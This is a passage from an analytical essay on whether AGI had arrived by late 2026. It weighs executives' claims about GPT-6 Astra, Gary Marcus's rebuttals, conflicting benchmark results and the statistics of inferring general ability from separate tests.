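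The gap between Metaculus in March and the LEAP panel in June is about 18 years, but it is harder to interpret because different people made the forecasts. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier than it would be under a rule that requires a robot to build a model car. But LEAP also requires top-tenth performance in every occupation and the agreement of a majority, which should make its date later. The panelists may also expect slower progress than Metaculus users do. To separate these causes, someone would have to ask the same people for dates under both rules.

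80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts by five kinds of expert and concludes that none of them seem especially reliable. Even if both dates turn out to be wrong, two dates from the same forecasters under different rules for deciding that AGI has been reached can still show how much the forecast depends on the rule.

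## Do the tests agree about the same system?

In September 2026, two prominent technology executives claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Researchers could now compare the results of different tests on a single existing system, instead of comparing forecasts about future ones.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his claim at the launch on 3 September. Live Science quotes him as saying that people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". AGI Society quotes a firmer remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

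AGI Society found no definition in Brockman's remarks. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it describes as systems generally smarter than humans, but the charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Neither definition specifies which tasks to test or what score counts as a pass.

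Earlier in the year, he had set a more specific standard that is easier to check. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he predicts an AGI that is still "jagged" but can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks with several steps. These scores seem too low to meet the "almost any" standard. But benchmark designers tend to choose difficult tasks, so Astra may be able to do a larger share of ordinary office work.

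Jensen Huang wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," congratulating OpenAI and announcing that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would follow. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Next Web points out that Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang offered no evidence that readers could check, though his financial interest doesn't make his claim false.

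Huang also didn't mention that in March he had accepted the creation of a $1 billion company as the test. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, an analyst interviewed by Roytburg (2026) thought Astra could build such a company in theory, but called the idea hypothetical until an AI agent, or one person with a model, had done it. Shortly before his September post, Huang had said that AGI didn't matter and that the term was effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

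### Marcus's replies

Gary Marcus responded to Brockman on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He thought the model was probably a genuine advance. He was particularly pleased that it wrote down explicit rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed symbolic models of this kind. But he didn't think success at the games proved AGI, and he said the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

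Marcus answered Huang three days later. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as objecting that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that, in the same reply, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria. This fits his earlier statement, since a model may be able to do a task nobody has yet asked it to do.

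Forrester, a consultancy that accepts that AGI has arrived, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped develop the definition in *A Definition of AGI* and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support this charge, because Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024 and the definition appeared in October 2025. But Forrester is right about how difficult the tasks are, and Roytburg is wrong to present them as things a well-educated adult can do. Marcus's complaint that Huang gave no definition doesn't depend on the ten tasks and is the stronger part of his reply.

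### Astra against the proposed tests

AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September. It assesses Astra against many proposed tests, from the imitation game to recent benchmarks, including tests of robots, game-playing and automated science. The imitation game and the Lovelace test are both labelled "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that the results come from earlier models. The table below also marks which results come from earlier models, for a selection of tests, and adds results from after September.

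| Test | Available evidence | Status for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Study with GPT-4.5 | Another model |
| Lovelace test | Earlier GPT models | Another model |
| Coffee test | No reported trial | Missing |
| Employment test | Scores on sample tasks, not whole jobs | Mostly missing |
| Battery in *A Definition of AGI* | Totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Another model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% | Pass or fail, depending on the harness |
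| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% with tools | Own score, no pass mark |
| 50 unpublished physics problems | 49 solved | Own score, no pass mark |
| Ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage | No known success | No verdict yet |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude | Another model |

The ARC-AGI-3 result comes closest to a clear pass, but ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet.

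To take the coffee test, Astra would have to be connected to a robot, and a failure might then be caused by the robot's hands rather than the model. OpenAI and outside testers have scored Astra on many separate office tasks, but for the employment test, those scores don't show what fraction of whole jobs it could do, because a job also involves deciding what to do next and dealing with the consequences of earlier mistakes.

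So far, the test results for Astra conflict less than you would expect from the public argument. Astra has neither passed nor failed most of the tests, because nobody has run them on it or because they have no pass mark.

### Better on one test, no better on another

The disagreement is clearer in the changes from OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from OpenAI, ARC Prize and Live Science:

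| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 |
| Hallucination rate, OpenAI's tests | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis | 92% | 51% |

Astra's results on the games alone would suggest a huge advance, but its score on the index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, was flat. A total can stay flat when gains and losses cancel out, and Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol in tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about large documents. It also ranked significantly lower on GDPval-AA v2, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

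The two hallucination rates are both supposed to measure how often the model invents facts, but one is about twelve times the other for the same model. They can't be counting the same thing over the same kind of question, so rates with the same name may not be comparable. Astra improved on Sol in both tests, but the two rates differ on whether a user should expect invented facts rarely or constantly.

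### Why passes by different models don't add up

People talk about what "AI" can do as if it were one system, so it is easy to credit a single system with abilities that are spread across several. In the same way, a family might have one member who plays the violin, another who can repair a boiler and a third who speaks Japanese, but nobody who can do more than one of these things.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Five models each take ten tests, and each has a 60% chance of passing any one of them, independently of the other results. The chance that at least one model passes a particular test is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The chance that every test has at least one model that passes it is therefore

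$$(1 - 0.4^5)^{10} \approx 90\%$$

The chance that any single model passes all ten is only about 3%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.6^{10})^5 \approx 3\%$$

A news report could truthfully announce that AI had passed all ten tests when no model had passed more than seven or eight.

AGI Society gives a real case from the same week as the claims, when OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had only helped to write it in formal code and verify it. The result was therefore evidence about what OpenAI could build, not about whether Astra was AGI, though many readers took it as further evidence about Astra.

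A newer model often passes every test that an older one passed, but Astra's losses against Sol show that this isn't guaranteed. It is especially doubtful for the imitation game. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes the GPT-4.5 study, in which people talked to a person and to the model for five minutes and then guessed which was human. A later model could be far more capable and still do worse because its developer had trained it to say that it is an AI.

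One model's failure also doesn't necessarily mean that another would fail. In Roytburg's article about Astra, the economist Basil Halperin says that AGI has absolutely not arrived by the standard of the ten tasks, and describes having to supervise GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. His experience is good evidence about GPT-5.6, but Astra might have needed less supervision, or more.

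Model names make this harder to track. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so a new score for "Astra" may belong to a different model from the one Huang praised. Even a single model's score can depend heavily on its setup. In ARC Prize's tests, the September model scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort in the Standard harness and 99.9% with high effort in the Provider Adapter. Anyone who claims that Astra passes a set of tests should be able to name one setup in which it passes them all.

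A company could avoid the problem by putting several models behind one interface. Testers could then fairly treat the combination as the system and credit it with everything its parts can do. But it would have to choose the right part for each task by itself, including tasks that need two parts at once, and testers would have to check that it could.

### The dispute in *Nature*

The other major argument of 2026 about whether AGI had arrived began before Astra. The case that Chen, Belkin and colleagues made in *Nature* for the view that it had rests on roughly three premises:

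1. The right comparison is with individual people.
2. Wide-ranging success at demanding tasks is good evidence of general intelligence, in machines as in people.
3. Leading language models have had that success.

Marcus and two other researchers published a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, mostly attack the second premise. They argue as follows:

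1. AGI has always meant flexible and reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones.
2. Success on benchmarks is weak evidence of this, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and developers can train for them.
3. The same behaviour can come from very different processes, so a machine's correct answers don't show that it has the abilities a person would have used.
4. Current systems are unreliable outside curated tests, lack lasting goals, and depend on people to set up, judge and correct their work.

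For the third point, they cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without, including ones they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. They also cite their own study, in which language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident answers, even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain.

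The news study shows why a matching score isn't enough, but it doesn't count against using behaviour as evidence, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour. A tester could likewise expose the pigeons' limits by giving them a slightly different task, such as sorting the photographs by whether the people in them know each other. A different inner process matters to a test of AGI when it causes failures on some tasks, and a wide enough range of tasks should reveal them.

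Their history also fits awkwardly with this argument. They cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as a well-known formal version of the original idea, but that measure counts only the rewards an agent earns, not how the agent produces its actions.

The economic evidence in their response is weaker still. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. The first is a forecast, and the second may reflect the firms as much as the models. Halperin suggests to Roytburg that the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is a cleaner economic signal. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise it by about one point. He says real rates have risen by three to four points since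 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but are still far below what explosive growth would imply. Real rates are useful evidence of what investors expect, but they can't settle whether a model has human breadth, because such a model might be too expensive or too tightly restricted to change the economy much.

Some of the response describes weaker systems than those of late 2026. It dismisses AI proofs of isolated Erdős problems as mostly fast searching and recombining of known techniques, and adds that some of those problems stayed open because few people had tried them. That explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many people had worked on. However, Alpöge chose the problem and steered Claude for six weeks, which fits the response's point about dependence on people.

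The two sides could agree on every score in the tables above and still disagree about AGI. This is partly because Quattrociocchi and colleagues require a system to pursue goals of its own, which an olympiad medal doesn't show. But the main disagreement is over how much we can infer about untested tasks from success at the tested ones. Chen and colleagues make this inference about machines, as everybody does about people, while their critics deny that it is valid for machines.

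### Can one test stand in for the rest?

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test. A single test might be enough, however, if scores on all tests rose and fell together, so whether a result on one test carries over to the others is partly a statistical question.

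The rankings in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* showed that test scores largely rise together. This could be because of one common factor or because developers improve everything at once.

Such correlations are useful for ranking models, but a claim of AGI needs a pass in every important area. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8 across models, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and a model scores two standard deviations above average on the first (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). If the scores follow the usual bell curve, its expected score on the second test is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of

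$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

If the pass mark on the second test is one standard deviation above average, the model has about an 84% chance of passing. If there are ten such tests and the errors are independent, its chance of passing them all is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%. The real chance is lower if the developer publicised the first test because the score was unusually good, since such scores are often partly due to luck or special preparation.

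Correlations across all models also exaggerate how well tests agree about the best ones, whose scores differ much less. For a correlation r across the full range of models, the correlation within a narrower group is approximately

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where u is the group's spread of scores on one test as a fraction of the full spread. If r is 0.9 and the leading models have a fifth of the full spread, r′ is only about 0.38. Two benchmarks could agree almost perfectly that Astra is better than GPT-4 and still disagree about whether it is better than Sol. The flat index and the huge gain on the games are therefore no evidence against a common factor. They do show how little one test may reveal about the next when the models are close together.

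A correlation also doesn't reveal a task that every model fails. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 in mathematics but no higher in long-term memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Anyone who used mathematics scores to predict results on the whole battery would have wrongly expected progress in all three.

The newer Astra may have a similar gap. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely poor at working out what the user wants, and that most reactions to it have been negative. This is one blogger's reading of informal feedback, not a measurement. But benchmark questions normally specify exactly what is required, so a model with this weakness could still score very well on nearly all benchmarks.
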